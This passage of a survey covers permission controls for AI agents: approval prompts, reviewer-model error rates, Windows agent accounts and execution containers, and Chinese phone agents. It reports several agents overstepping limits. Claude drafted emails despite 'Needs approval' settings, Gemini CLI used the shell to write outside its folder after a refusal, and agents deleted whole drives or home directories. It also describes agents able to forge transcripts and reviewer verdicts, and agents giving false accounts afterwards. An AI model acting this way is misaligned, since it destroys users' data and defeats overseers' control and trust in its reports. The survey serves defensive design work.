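Reading approval prompts more carefully would not always help, because a prompt usually shows a command but not what it will do to the user's files. Zhong and colleagues cite "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what would happen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products with even less informative prompts, which read "Allow this action?"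 with no context, so users were essentially guessing.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This may well be a better use of their attention, but someone still has to watch the agent.

### How often a second model gets it wrong

Published error rates for model reviewers vary widely.

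| Test | Reviewer | Bad actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that exceeded what users had authorised, and 10,000 ordinary ones | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Claude Code | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues: software maintenance tasks | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| The same | Codex | 93% | 10% |
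| The same | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

The last three rows come from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Its samples of bad actions were small, from 24 for Claude Code to 84 for Codex, but the gap between its results and Anthropic's is too wide to be chance. Anthropic's testers saw plainly dangerous commands, while most of the bad actions in Yang's study looked like ordinary work.

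In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting files that belonged to someone else, and the reviewer approved. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't stated that limit. Of the 143 bad actions in the study, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

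Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change. The reviewers then approved between 8% and 26% of the same bad actions and blocked fewer acceptable ones. Stronger reviewing models helped much less. They didn't help for Codex and Qwen Code, and Claude Opus 5.5 looked stricter only because it refused to answer, which Claude Code treats as a block. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

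Anthropic found a similar problem with its own reviewer. In most of the mistakes Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be judged against how people actually behave. Among sessions its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

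In a test by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

### What five commercial agents offered in 2026

In 2012, Franziska Roesner proposed that a system could treat a tap as permission. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, she and Alexandra Michael surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions, then tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026.

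The proposals had three main aims. Twelve tried to save users effort, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language or by predicting the rules from the request. Eleven expressed the rules in a precise formal language. Twelve enforced them with ordinary code or the user's own decisions rather than a model's judgement. No system achieved all three, although several achieved two. Six proposals didn't specify what kind of attack or failure they were meant to stop.

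Michael and Roesner gave the commercial agents access to a test email account or a local folder, asked them to do simple tasks under each setting, and then tried to withdraw the access.

| Agent | How users controlled it | What users could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Make "Needs approval" always ask |
| Claude Cowork | Prompts for access to a folder | Withdraw access from a session that had received it |
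| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for every action that needed permission | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | Approve or refuse its actions there |
| Codex | Prompts, with optional automatic review | Choose which tools the automatic review covered |

The products alternated between prompting users constantly and making automatic decisions that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT was the clearest case. In chat mode it asked for approval for everything, but in agent mode it opened Gmail in its remote browser without asking.

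Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when its "Needs approval" setting was on, and a technical log in the browser marked the action as needing no approval. When researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen this setting couldn't know when it would apply.

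Claude Cowork had a different fault in that earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and kept their folder permissions, although new sessions started without them. A user who let Cowork delete files in a folder in May could reopen that session months later, and it would still have permission to do so. The researchers found that users could permanently revoke such a permission only through the operating system's own controls, where suitable ones existed, or by uninstalling the app.

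Commercial agents generally did better than the research proposals at letting users change permissions later. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed this. The walkthroughs describe five closed-source products as they appeared from outside in early summer, and these products change often. Anthropic has since changed its default, which moved its products further towards automatic review.

### Why a check in one tool does not bind the process

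Also, a runtime can enforce its rules only on actions that pass through it. Suppose Ana forbids her agent's file-reading tool to open her credentials file. The tool is part of the runtime and checks each path against her rule before opening anything, so it blocks the read. But the agent can also run shell commands. The shell starts a new process, which calls open() itself without running the tool's check, and the kernel checks only whether Ana may read the file.

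Anderson required that the system always invoke its reference monitor. The check in Ana's tool doesn't meet that requirement because it covers only one of several routes to the same file. An SELinux rule, or a sandbox around the whole agent, covers all of those routes.

Zhong and colleagues found this gap in 77 of their 290 reports. Most agent makers try to narrow it by filtering the text of shell commands, and several ship more than a hundred filter rules. But the text of a command doesn't reliably show what the command will do. An agent blocked from using the usual command for deleting files can still delete them with a line of Python.

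In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues argue that coding agents now do much of an operating system's work, because they manage files, start processes and load extensions. Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged level, where an operating system's kernel runs. The researchers took 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each inside an agent.

Only 11 had carried over with essentially the same behaviour, and 65 were missing. Most of the missing ones were protections, such as separate privilege levels, resource limits, and a way to undo a half-finished series of steps. Another 26 existed in a weakened form that depended on the model following an instruction, or on a check that the agent could avoid by another route.

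Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even with approval prompts off. In all five runs with a live model, the agent used the shell to write the file there, four times after the file tool had refused. The model had a task to finish and another tool that worked, and nothing suggests that it meant to defeat a safeguard.

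"Missing" means that the researchers found no counterpart in the documentation and literature they surveyed, so the count of 65 is not a count of vulnerabilities. They judged most of the mechanisms by analysis alone. They also looked only inside the agent, so an outside control, such as a container that limits the agent's memory, doesn't change their verdict. Of the 25 test results, 16 matched the analysis, 7 made it more precise, and 2 moved a mechanism from "missing" to "weakened".

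### Two accidents without an attacker

On 27 November 2025, a user known as Tassos M asked Google's Antigravity to clear a project's cache, a folder of temporary files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent ran a Windows command that deleted everything on his D: drive. The command included an option that turns off Windows' usual confirmation prompt. Tassos was running Antigravity in Turbo mode, so the agent didn't ask for his approval either. Attempts to recover the files largely failed, but a press report collected by the database says he had copies of most of them on another drive. He took part of the blame for trusting the tool and put the rest on its designers. Google said it was investigating.

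In July 2026, several users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported that it had deleted their files. The investor Matt Shumer said he had lost almost everything on his Mac, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, explained that the model had tried to create a temporary folder by changing $HOME, a setting that normally holds the location of the user's home directory, and had then deleted the home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access without the sandbox or automatic review. OpenAI had found in its own evaluations that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

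No attacker was involved in either case, and the agents used only the access their users already had. Codex's default sandbox would have stopped the agents from deleting a home directory outside the project folder, but these users had turned it off.

A prompt might have worked better for the Windows command than for the command to delete $HOME. The Windows command named the whole drive, so someone who knew such commands could have spotted the error. The $HOME command is harder to judge because the reader has to know which folder $HOME refers to when the command runs.

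### Why the log names the user

An operating system's log of these deletions could record the time, the program and every file without showing whether the agent or the user deleted them. Because the agent ran under the user's ID, the log would attribute the deletions to Tassos or Shumer. Even if it named the program that removed the files, a person could have run that program too.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the agent's lack of its own principal. The operating system has no separate name to log for the agent. It also doesn't record whether Ana or a reviewing model approved an action, or whether nobody did, because approval happens in the runtime before the kernel receives the request.

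The agent's transcript contains such details, but it is weak evidence. An operating system's kernel writes its audit log, and ordinary programs can't change it, whereas an agent's transcript is stored in files that the agent's tools can modify. With approval prompts off, Claude Code and Codex both let the agent rewrite its transcript, and all three products in the study accepted a forged entry as a message from the user when they resumed a session. Codex also kept its automatic reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent could write to.

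The agent's account to the user afterwards is no more reliable. In 68% of the reports in Zhong's collection that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account.

Li and colleagues call for an unalterable log, kept outside the agent, that records every action and the input that led to it. An investigator could then see whether a deletion followed from Ana's request or from a sentence in a web page. Running the agent under a separate account would solve a smaller part of the problem, since the log would show whether Ana or the agent acted.

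### When a prompt is worth the interruption

People are poor at answering hundreds of prompts about routine commands, and a reviewing model did much better on clearly dangerous commands. Asking a person makes the most sense for rare, irreversible acts. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell what happened to the data, the user never recovered all of it. An email sent to the wrong person or a leaked password can't be taken back.

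A person may also know things that nobody wrote down. Most of the bad actions in Yang's study broke unstated rules, and even a stronger reviewer can't apply a rule it was never given. The user who wanted old experiment files deleted would probably have objected to a list that included a colleague's work.

Anthropic, which has promoted automatic review more than most, still says that auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

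Making prompts rare is not enough, because Anthropic's testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompt also has to describe the action's effect in terms the user can judge, such as "delete all 60,000 files on drive D". This is easy when an agent calls a named function to send an email or make a payment, but much harder with a shell command, whose effects may not be clear until it runs.

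Ana's agent could search the folder for receipts and add up the amounts without interrupting her. Before emailing the accountant, it would show her the address, the total and a preview of each attachment, and she would probably notice a bank statement among them. If she were asleep, the email would wait until morning. The delay hardly matters for a monthly total, but an agent that answers urgent messages overnight would need either standing permission to send replies or somebody awake to approve each one.

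## Windows agent accounts and execution containers, 2025 to 2026

An approval prompt doesn't change whose account an agent runs under. In October 2025, Microsoft announced an arrangement that gives the agent its own account on the PC. A year later it released Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let developers and administrators list the files and servers an agent may use and have the operating system enforce the list.

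### A second account that Windows sets up

Few people keep a second account for risky programs, as Alpert observed, but Windows can now create one for an agent. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced the idea for Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that works by clicking, typing and scrolling on the screen. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page that the company revised twice before the end of the year, outlines how the arrangement works.

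1. An administrator of the PC turns on a setting called "Experimental agentic features". It is off by default, and turning it on affects everyone who uses the PC.
2. Windows creates a standard account for the agent, meaning one without administrator rights.
3. The agent works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while Ana carries on using hers.
4. When the agent tries to open a file, Windows looks for the agent's account in the file's access control list, which records what each account may do with the file.
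5. Windows attributes the agent's actions to the agent's account.

Windows treats the agent much like another person, so during the preview, people who tried to turn off their PCs could see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC" when the other user was Copilot.

The new account gives the agent its own access rules. Microsoft compares sharing a folder with an agent to sharing it with a relative or coworker who uses the same PC. The agent can't access most of Ana's user profile, the folder that holds her files and settings, unless she shares it. If her cloud credentials are in a hidden folder there, the agent can't read them by default, whereas TCC and Claude Code's sandbox both left them readable.

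A separate desktop also makes it harder for the agent to approve its own requests, because the agent can see and access Ana's desktop only in limited ways.

The separation makes ordinary tasks harder. Browsers normally keep saved sign-ins in the user's profile, so the agent's browser wouldn't start out signed in to Ana's bank or email. That protects her bank account, but the receipts task needs her email. She would have to sign in for the agent or give it another way to send mail, and the agent could then use whatever access that gave it.

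The agent account can also open folders that every signed-in user can open, and run apps installed for all users. To keep an app away from agents, someone has to install it only for specific users.

### Six folders at once

In the first preview, turning on the setting gave agents read and write access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. The only way to withdraw that access was to turn off the whole feature.

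A December 2025 preview version of Windows let users choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent, and Windows asked by default. But one choice still covered all six folders. Ana can't share Downloads, where the receipts are, without also sharing the tax return in Documents. Windows was less precise here than macOS, where TCC asks about Downloads and Documents separately. The agent also gets permission to change her files, though it only needs to read the receipts.

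Under the principles on Microsoft's own support page, agent privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", but "Allow always" for six folders meets none of these criteria. Microsoft described the feature as a preview and promised finer controls before general release.

### Connectors

Agents on Windows can also use agent connectors, which are MCP servers that link an agent to an app or a system tool. Developers list connectors in a registry on the PC, where agents can find the ones available to them. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes a proxy between the agent and the connector that handles consent, keeps records and applies security rules.

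By default, the registry offers only connectors that are signed and properly packaged, declare the capabilities they need, and can run in containment, such as under an agent's account. Developers can relax these checks on their own machines to test unfinished connectors. In the December preview, connectors ran inside the agent workspace by default, and Windows required the user's approval before an agent could run them.

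This closes a gap in Claude Code's sandbox, which doesn't cover local MCP servers. A signature identifies who made a connector but doesn't establish that the agent is using the connector for the right purpose. If Ana enables a connector that can send mail, her permission covers the agent and the connector but not any particular message.

### Microsoft's own warnings

Microsoft released the feature with a warning that models may hallucinate and behave unexpectedly. It also warned that prompt injection, which it calls cross-prompt injection, could lead an agent to leak data or install malware.

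A separate account limits the damage from such an attack without preventing it. Hidden instructions in a receipt could no longer make the agent read Ana's credentials file, but they could make it read her tax return, because Documents is one of the six folders. The rules Microsoft described for the workspace cover files, apps and connectors. They don't restrict which servers the agent can contact, so it could then upload what it had read.

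Microsoft relied partly on supervision to address the remaining risk. Users can watch Copilot Actions work and take over at any time, and it may ask for further approval before a sensitive step. One aim on the support page is for users to approve every request for their data and every action. Following that aim literally would produce the stream of prompts that Anthropic's testers stopped reading.

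### Execution containers, June 2026

The agent workspace suits an agent that uses a desktop for a while. A coding agent instead writes small programs and runs them one after another, and giving each program its own desktop would be slow. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced an early preview of MXC for both kinds of agent.

MXC is a set of software components that developers build into their own products. Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* notes that nobody buys MXC as a product. Microsoft published the source code, and MXC also works on Linux, where it uses bubblewrap by default, and on macOS, where it uses Seatbelt. GitHub adopted it early for its command-line coding agent on Windows.

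The developer writes a policy in a structured text format. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) divides it into three parts.

| Part of the policy | What it can specify |
|---|---|
| Files | Folders the program may read, folders it may change, and folders it may not open |
| Network | Whether to block outgoing connections by default, and which destinations to allow |
| Screen and input | Whether the program may use the clipboard, the display and other parts of the graphical interface |

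A sample in the project's June instructions let a program read the installed developer tools and write to a temporary folder, blocked its outgoing connections, and stopped it after 30 seconds.

Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, read the source code and traced how a program starts in the standard Windows container.

1. The app that runs the agent gives MXC a command and the policy for it.
2. MXC creates an identity for the container. Windows gives this identity almost no access to begin with.
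3. MXC adds the access that the policy allows.
4. It creates the new process in a suspended state, with fresh environment variables. These are settings that a program normally inherits from whatever started it, and developers often keep access keys in them.
5. It attaches the restrictions on the clipboard, simulated input and similar functions, and only then lets the process run.
6. When the process ends, MXC returns its output to the app.

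Because step 4 comes before step 5, the program never runs an instruction without its restrictions. It can't loosen them later, because the policy remains outside its control. Microsoft explains in its October 2026 announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, that "an agent cannot be its own security authority." Anderson's reference monitor was based on the same principle.

### Processes, sessions and cloud PCs

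Microsoft offers several strengths of isolation, and the developer's app normally selects one. MXC doesn't work out for itself how dangerous a task is.

| Type | What separates the agent from the user | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | A restricted identity for one program | Code that an agent has just written |
| Session isolation | A separate account and Windows session | Long tasks that run alongside the user's work |
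| MicroVM | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | Sensitive data or untrusted code |
| Windows 365 for Agents | A different computer, in Microsoft's cloud | Large numbers of company agents |

Within process isolation, MXC does choose the sandboxing method automatically, because Windows PCs differ in what they support. The June version first looked for a new Windows function that builds the whole sandbox in one call. On a PC without it, the standard version of MXC used AppContainer, an older Windows sandbox, and enforced the file rules by editing the access control lists on the user's real files and folders. It had to remove those entries afterwards, and it kept records so it could clean up after a crash. Ana could therefore run the same agent under the same policy on two PCs and get rather different enforcement.

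Session isolation works much like the agent workspace. Windows creates an account for the agent, and the app that started the agent has to share folders with that account one by one. The agent doesn't get Ana's profile, her saved secrets or her sign-in. It can't see her clipboard or interfere with her keyboard and mouse. But in June, Microsoft planned to support only non-interactive sessions in the first release, which would leave out agents that need a screen.

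Holmwood found that when an app shared a folder, Windows gave the agent everything inside it, so a request to share the whole C: drive would have exposed nearly the whole computer. MXC included a filter, which its developers labelled an emergency measure, that discarded requests for drive roots and for system folders such as the Windows directory. The developers acknowledged in their notes that it missed some alternative spellings of the same locations. Microsoft had not documented the exact rights of the agent's account, because they depended on a part of Windows it hadn't yet released.

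Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a cloud PC instead of the user's computer. The company manages the cloud PC and can discard it if an attacker takes it over. The agent can't reach Ana's own files unless somebody copies them there or connects the cloud PC to a service that holds them. This works well for a company agent that processes invoices from a shared system, but it is less useful for an agent that sorts out the Downloads folder on Ana's laptop.

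### A coding agent and a server configuration

In its October announcement, Microsoft explains MXC using the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to change files in the website's repository, the folder that holds the code, and run the tools that build and test the site. It may also need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site runs, but it shouldn't change that configuration.

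| Resource | Read | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Website repository | Yes | Yes |
| Build and test tools | Yes | No |
| Live server's configuration | Yes | No |
| Everything else | No | No |

If a test fails, an agent might conclude that the quickest solution is to edit the server configuration. In *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft notes that this could seem reasonable to the agent and still exceed what the developer meant to allow. The edit could also take down the live site. Without a boundary, an agent running as the developer would make the change. Under the policy above, Windows blocks the write to the file, whichever tool or script the agent uses.

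This is a good use of a fixed policy because the developer only has to predict which files the update should leave alone, not how the agent will update the site.

The protection depends on where the configuration is, though. If it is a file on the developer's PC, MXC can make it read-only. If the agent changes it by signing in to a hosting company's website, MXC can block or allow the connection, but it can't allow reading and refuse editing. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) notes this limit. MXC controls a program on the local machine, while the remote service decides whether a signed-in account may change something on GitHub or in the cloud. The developer therefore needs to give the agent an account with read-only rights on that service too.

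The policy is also correct only for this task. If the developer asks the agent the next day to raise the upload size limit, the agent may need to edit only the server configuration. MXC would enforce the old policy just as reliably, blocking that edit while allowing changes to the rest of the site that the new task doesn't require.

### From preview to release

When it released the June preview, Microsoft warned in the project's instructions that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some policies generated by its own tools were "overly permissive". On Windows, a policy could not yet name folders that the agent must never open, or limit connections to particular hosts. Microsoft had been more confident about the agent workspace the year before, when it said it would defend that boundary under its rules for fixing security flaws.

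Microsoft released MXC 1.0 on 7 October 2026. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's public notes on the project, records that the warning was removed from the instructions a day earlier. By then, process containers on Windows could block access to forbidden folders. The notes still recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker, because nothing in the underlying sandboxes changed the day the warning was removed.

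Programmers on Hacker News disagreed about the release. Some liked having one policy format for three operating systems, because setting up each system's sandbox correctly is hard. One commenter had almost no confidence in the result and thought the documentation read as if a language model had been told to make everything work no matter what. Another claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but offered no evidence when asked. Willison objected that MXC couldn't by itself limit a Mac program to named websites, although Anthropic's sandbox, built on the same parts of macOS, could. According to Microsoft's documentation, Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox system, has no such function. Microsoft advises developers to put the list of sites on a proxy.

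The release covered only part of what Microsoft had announced.

| Feature | Latest announced status |
|---|---|
| Agent accounts and agent workspace | Preview, late 2025 |
| Agent connectors | Preview, late 2025 |
| MXC and its process containers on Windows 11 | Generally available, October 2026 |
| MicroVMs in MXC | Experimental, October 2026 |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Generally available, June 2026 |
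| MXC inside those cloud PCs | Promised, June 2026 |
| Central management of MXC policies | Promised "soon", October 2026 |
| Company identities for local agents | Promised "soon", October 2026 |

Agent makers' support for MXC was also partial. Spcnet.it listed GitHub Copilot and Codex among the products that already worked with it, and Claude Code among those whose support was still to come.

### Identities and controls for companies

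The promised features are mostly for companies, which want to know what agents their employees are running. They involve three Microsoft services. Entra manages the accounts employees use to sign in, Intune applies settings to company PCs, and Agent 365 keeps track of AI agents.

In May 2026, Microsoft announced that Agent 365 would discover and manage agents on Windows PCs, starting with OpenClaw and continuing with others such as Claude Code. An agent is contained only if something makes it use a container, so one whose developer has never adopted MXC runs in the account of the employee who installed it, with all her access. An administrator has to find such an agent before deciding what to do about it. Microsoft planned to let administrators use Intune to require MXC isolation and set file rules for it.

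These controls took longer than Microsoft first suggested. In June, Microsoft was aiming for a July preview that linked MXC to the company's security and management services, according to *Los contenedores de Microsoft para agentes de IA suenan bien* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). In October, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) still described Intune policies for MXC's process containers as coming in the near future.

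In session isolation, Windows can run an agent under either a local account or an identity from Entra, and it attributes everything in the session to that identity. With an Entra identity, company administrators would be able to recognise the same agent across machines and manage its access as they manage an employee's.

Microsoft also has a lighter option for coding assistants that need to stay in the developer's own session. According to its *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the system can tag the processes an agent starts so that administrators can tell them from the developer's own. Tagging makes the records clearer but, unlike a separate account, doesn't limit what the agent can open, so the developer has to add a container to do that.

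### Who writes the policy

Microsoft relies on developers and IT administrators to define what an agent may use. That suits the website example, where the company employs people who know which folder holds the code and which file keeps the server running. But Ana has no administrator, and her agent's developer doesn't know what she will ask for.

MXC's audit mode runs a program, records everything it touches and drafts a policy for the developer from the results. The sandbox is off during recording, so Microsoft warns developers never to use this mode with code they don't trust. Audit mode has the same weakness for agents as AppArmor's learning mode. An agent may also open files it didn't need, and the draft would then list them as necessary.

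TIC's en la Web, a Spanish blog by a writer who builds websites for small businesses, raised the same question when Microsoft first announced MXC. The writer thought the idea was sensible but asked who would define the rules, and complained that such announcements promise control without explaining what it costs to set up. He also argued that a container does nothing about an agent's intentions. Microsoft's case for MXC partly answers the point about intentions, but not the one about cost. Microsoft argues that customers otherwise have to choose between giving agents unrestricted access and blocking them, and a boundary is useful because nobody can be sure what an agent will decide to do.

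A narrow policy can also block legitimate work. One Hacker News commenter wanted a sandbox that starts with very little access and lists what it has blocked, so the user can grant more access later while the agent works on something else. Others suggested that OpenShell, which NVIDIA has brought to Windows on top of MXC, partly does this. Someone still has to judge each rule the agent proposes, and home users like Ana have to do it themselves.

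An app can send MXC a different policy with each command, so a policy can fit a single task if someone describes the task in MXC's terms. To process the receipts, Ana's agent could run its script with read access to one folder, write access to another and no network connection. This would protect her tax return much better than the choice between giving the agent access to six folders or none.

Sending the email is harder to control. The policy, like the sandboxes for coding agents, can allow a connection to Ana's email provider, but it has no field for the accountant's address, the total or the reason for the message.

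## Phone agents that operate other apps, 2025 to 2026

On a phone, an agent usually has to send Ana's email through a separate app, but phone makers designed their systems to stop one app from operating another. In 2025 and 2026, they gave their own assistants two ways around this restriction. An assistant can press the other app's buttons or call a function the app offers, such as "send message".

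### Why one app cannot press another's buttons

To operate an app, an agent needs to see the app's screen and tap its buttons, and Android restricts both. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Restricted screen reading*, since Android 10 only apps with signature permissions can capture the screen without the user's consent. Android reserves these permissions for software signed with the phone maker's key. No ordinary permission lets an app send taps to another app.

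Without these limits, a free game could open Ana's banking app while she slept and transfer her money, because the banking app would treat the game's taps as hers.

Android has two older exceptions. The first is accessibility services, which read the screen and operate apps for people with disabilities, such as someone who can't use their hands. Once the user switches a service on in the settings, it works across apps, like a program with the Mac's Accessibility permission.

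Agents have used this exception too. In 2025 Google demonstrated Project Astra, an assistant that operated a phone to find a document online, scroll through it and search YouTube. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) explains that the prototype recorded the screen and sent its taps through the accessibility system. The prototype also took over the phone while it worked, and an incoming call could have disrupted it.

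The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, examined six phones with AI agents. *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that the agents could turn on accessibility permissions without notifying users, read bank card passwords and chats, and press buttons. Some phones turned the permissions off after a task, but others turned them on to book a taxi and left them on.

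An app could protect itself by refusing to work with accessibility services, but doing so would also shut out the disabled people who depend on them.

The second exception is INJECT_EVENTS, a system permission that lets a program send simulated taps and keystrokes to other apps. Phone makers normally reserve it for their own system components. An app from the store can't get it by asking the user, but a phone maker can give it to a partner.

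### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, the Chinese phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153 with a built-in assistant, Doubao, from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. ZTE sold the phone to developers and industry professionals for 3,499 yuan, about $495. It gave the assistant access to the screen and Android's INJECT_EVENTS permission, which lets an app send taps and keystrokes to other apps. On a spoken request, the assistant could compare prices, place orders and reply to messages across apps.

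An industry expert quoted by Sacks said that when a task needed planning, the phone uploaded a screenshot at each step. ByteDance's model processed the screenshots in the cloud but did not store them or use them for training.

Restrictions appeared within days.

| App | What users encountered |
|---|---|
| WeChat | A forced logout, with a warning about an abnormal login environment |
| Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank | A message telling them to turn off the assistant before continuing |
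| Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app | Requests to prove they were human, and later a block |
| Alipay | A block |
| Some games | Removal from the game |

Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that WeChat, which Tencent owns, said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security controls.

ByteDance soon scaled back the assistant, announcing that it would stay out of financial transactions, competitive play and attempts to raise game scores, according to *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The INJECT_EVENTS permission had let the assistant press buttons in these apps, but the apps could still log the user out.

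### Security or business

The apps' main security argument was that they could not tell the agent's actions from the user's. Sacks reports that banks found the two impossible to distinguish, which made fraud harder to detect. 母 (2026) explains in *150多款App拒绝“豆包手机”* that an app's security system also struggles to tell the agent's simulated taps from those of cheating software.

Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, was surprised that ZTE had granted the access without the app developers' consent. He also asked who would be accountable for an agent's mistakes. If Doubao paid the wrong person, the bank's records would look as if the customer had made the payment, much as the file logs in earlier accidents listed the user instead of the agent.

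ByteDance replied that it had not hacked anything. The assistant needed the user's authorisation before it could operate the phone, and the company said the assistant would not handle payments or identity checks. ByteDance's defenders thought the apps' owners were protecting their business. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake".

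There is good evidence for the business motive. An analyst interviewed for Huxiu's article described a food delivery app whose customers order through an agent, so they never see its recommendations or advertisements and the company is left to organise couriers. Alibaba evidently doesn't object to every shopping agent, because its apps refuse Doubao while its own assistant, Qwen, can already place orders through Taobao's instant delivery service.

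But the apps' developers can have a business motive and still be right about security. Ana can accept a risk to her own money, but her agreement doesn't help her bank tell who is making a transfer. She also can't consent for the friends whose messages appear in her chats. Android normally requires both the user and the developer to agree to an action between apps, but INJECT_EVENTS let ByteDance act with only the user's agreement.

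In a US lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, the court found, according to Huxiu, that the actions of Perplexity's shopping agent came from the user, but that Amazon could still block the agent under its terms of service. Six American banks have since published principles asking agents to identify themselves and get explicit authorisation before operating an account. An agent that did both would address the banks' complaint much better than one that simulates a user's taps.

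### Asking the apps first

On the day the Doubao phone went on sale, a Chinese industry standards committee published guidelines prohibiting agents from imitating users to get past an app's verification. Lv and her co-authors noted that a system in which both the user and the app give permission would take time to set up.

The government followed in May 2026 with a policy for AI agents, which Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes as a set of high-level opinions from three agencies. The news site Forkast says the policy divides decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. These categories cover when an agent needs its user's permission, but they don't settle whether it also needs the app's.

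ByteDance introduced its own protocol, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), before launching a second phone, the NaviX Ultra, in September 2026. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* explains that developers can allow or refuse automation for a whole app, a particular page or an intended action. For example, a shop could let the agent search for products but keep it out of the payment page.

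For the first 30 days, the assistant did not operate third-party apps by default. ByteDance then began allowing it to operate apps whose developers had not refused, in stages according to risk. Under the protocol, developers again have a say in the decision, but those who don't respond are treated as having agreed. They can still refuse later.

By mid-October, the companies behind more than 150 apps had refused to let the agent operate them. The apps included WeChat, Taobao, Alipay, Meituan's delivery services and other AI apps such as DeepSeek. ByteDance's published list gives no reasons. Phone owners can still use these apps by hand. Huxiu concluded from users' reports that the agent worked reliably in ByteDance's and ZTE's apps and only a few others. In the shopping app JD.com, it could compare prices and fill a basket, then leave the payment to the user.

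Some NaviX Ultra owners had trouble even when they operated apps themselves. On 24 September, the game *Honor of Kings* logged them out with a warning about their device. ByteDance said its assistant had not interacted with the game. A technology blogger told Huxiu that the game's security software might react to the phone's built-in ability to automate apps, even if the user had not turned on any of its AI features. Many owners could play again by 2 October, but in mid-October Yicai Global still described the cause as unconfirmed.

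StepFun, another Chinese AI company, took a different approach with its STEPX Neo phone in October. Its agent uses only functions that app developers choose to offer, rather than reading the screen or simulating taps, so developers control exactly what it can do. Close to 100 companies agreed to take part, including Alipay, which had refused Doubao, but many allow the agent to do very little. Meituan opened its errand service but not its food delivery, and WeChat did not take part.

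### AppFunctions

Google has built both methods into Android. With AppFunctions, available on Android 16 and later, an app declares functions for assistants to call. In an early example, the user asks Google's assistant, Gemini, for pictures of a cat, and Gemini calls a function in Samsung's Gallery app and displays the photos without opening the app. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) says Gemini could also use functions in calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several makers.

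Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains how a developer offers a function. The developer utzcoz used Android's source code to trace what the system does with each call. These are the main steps.

1. The app's developer declares a function and describes it in ordinary language. A task app might offer createTask, with separate fields for a title, a time and a place.
2. Android indexes the function so that assistants can find it.
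3. The assistant chooses a function and fills in the fields from the user's request.
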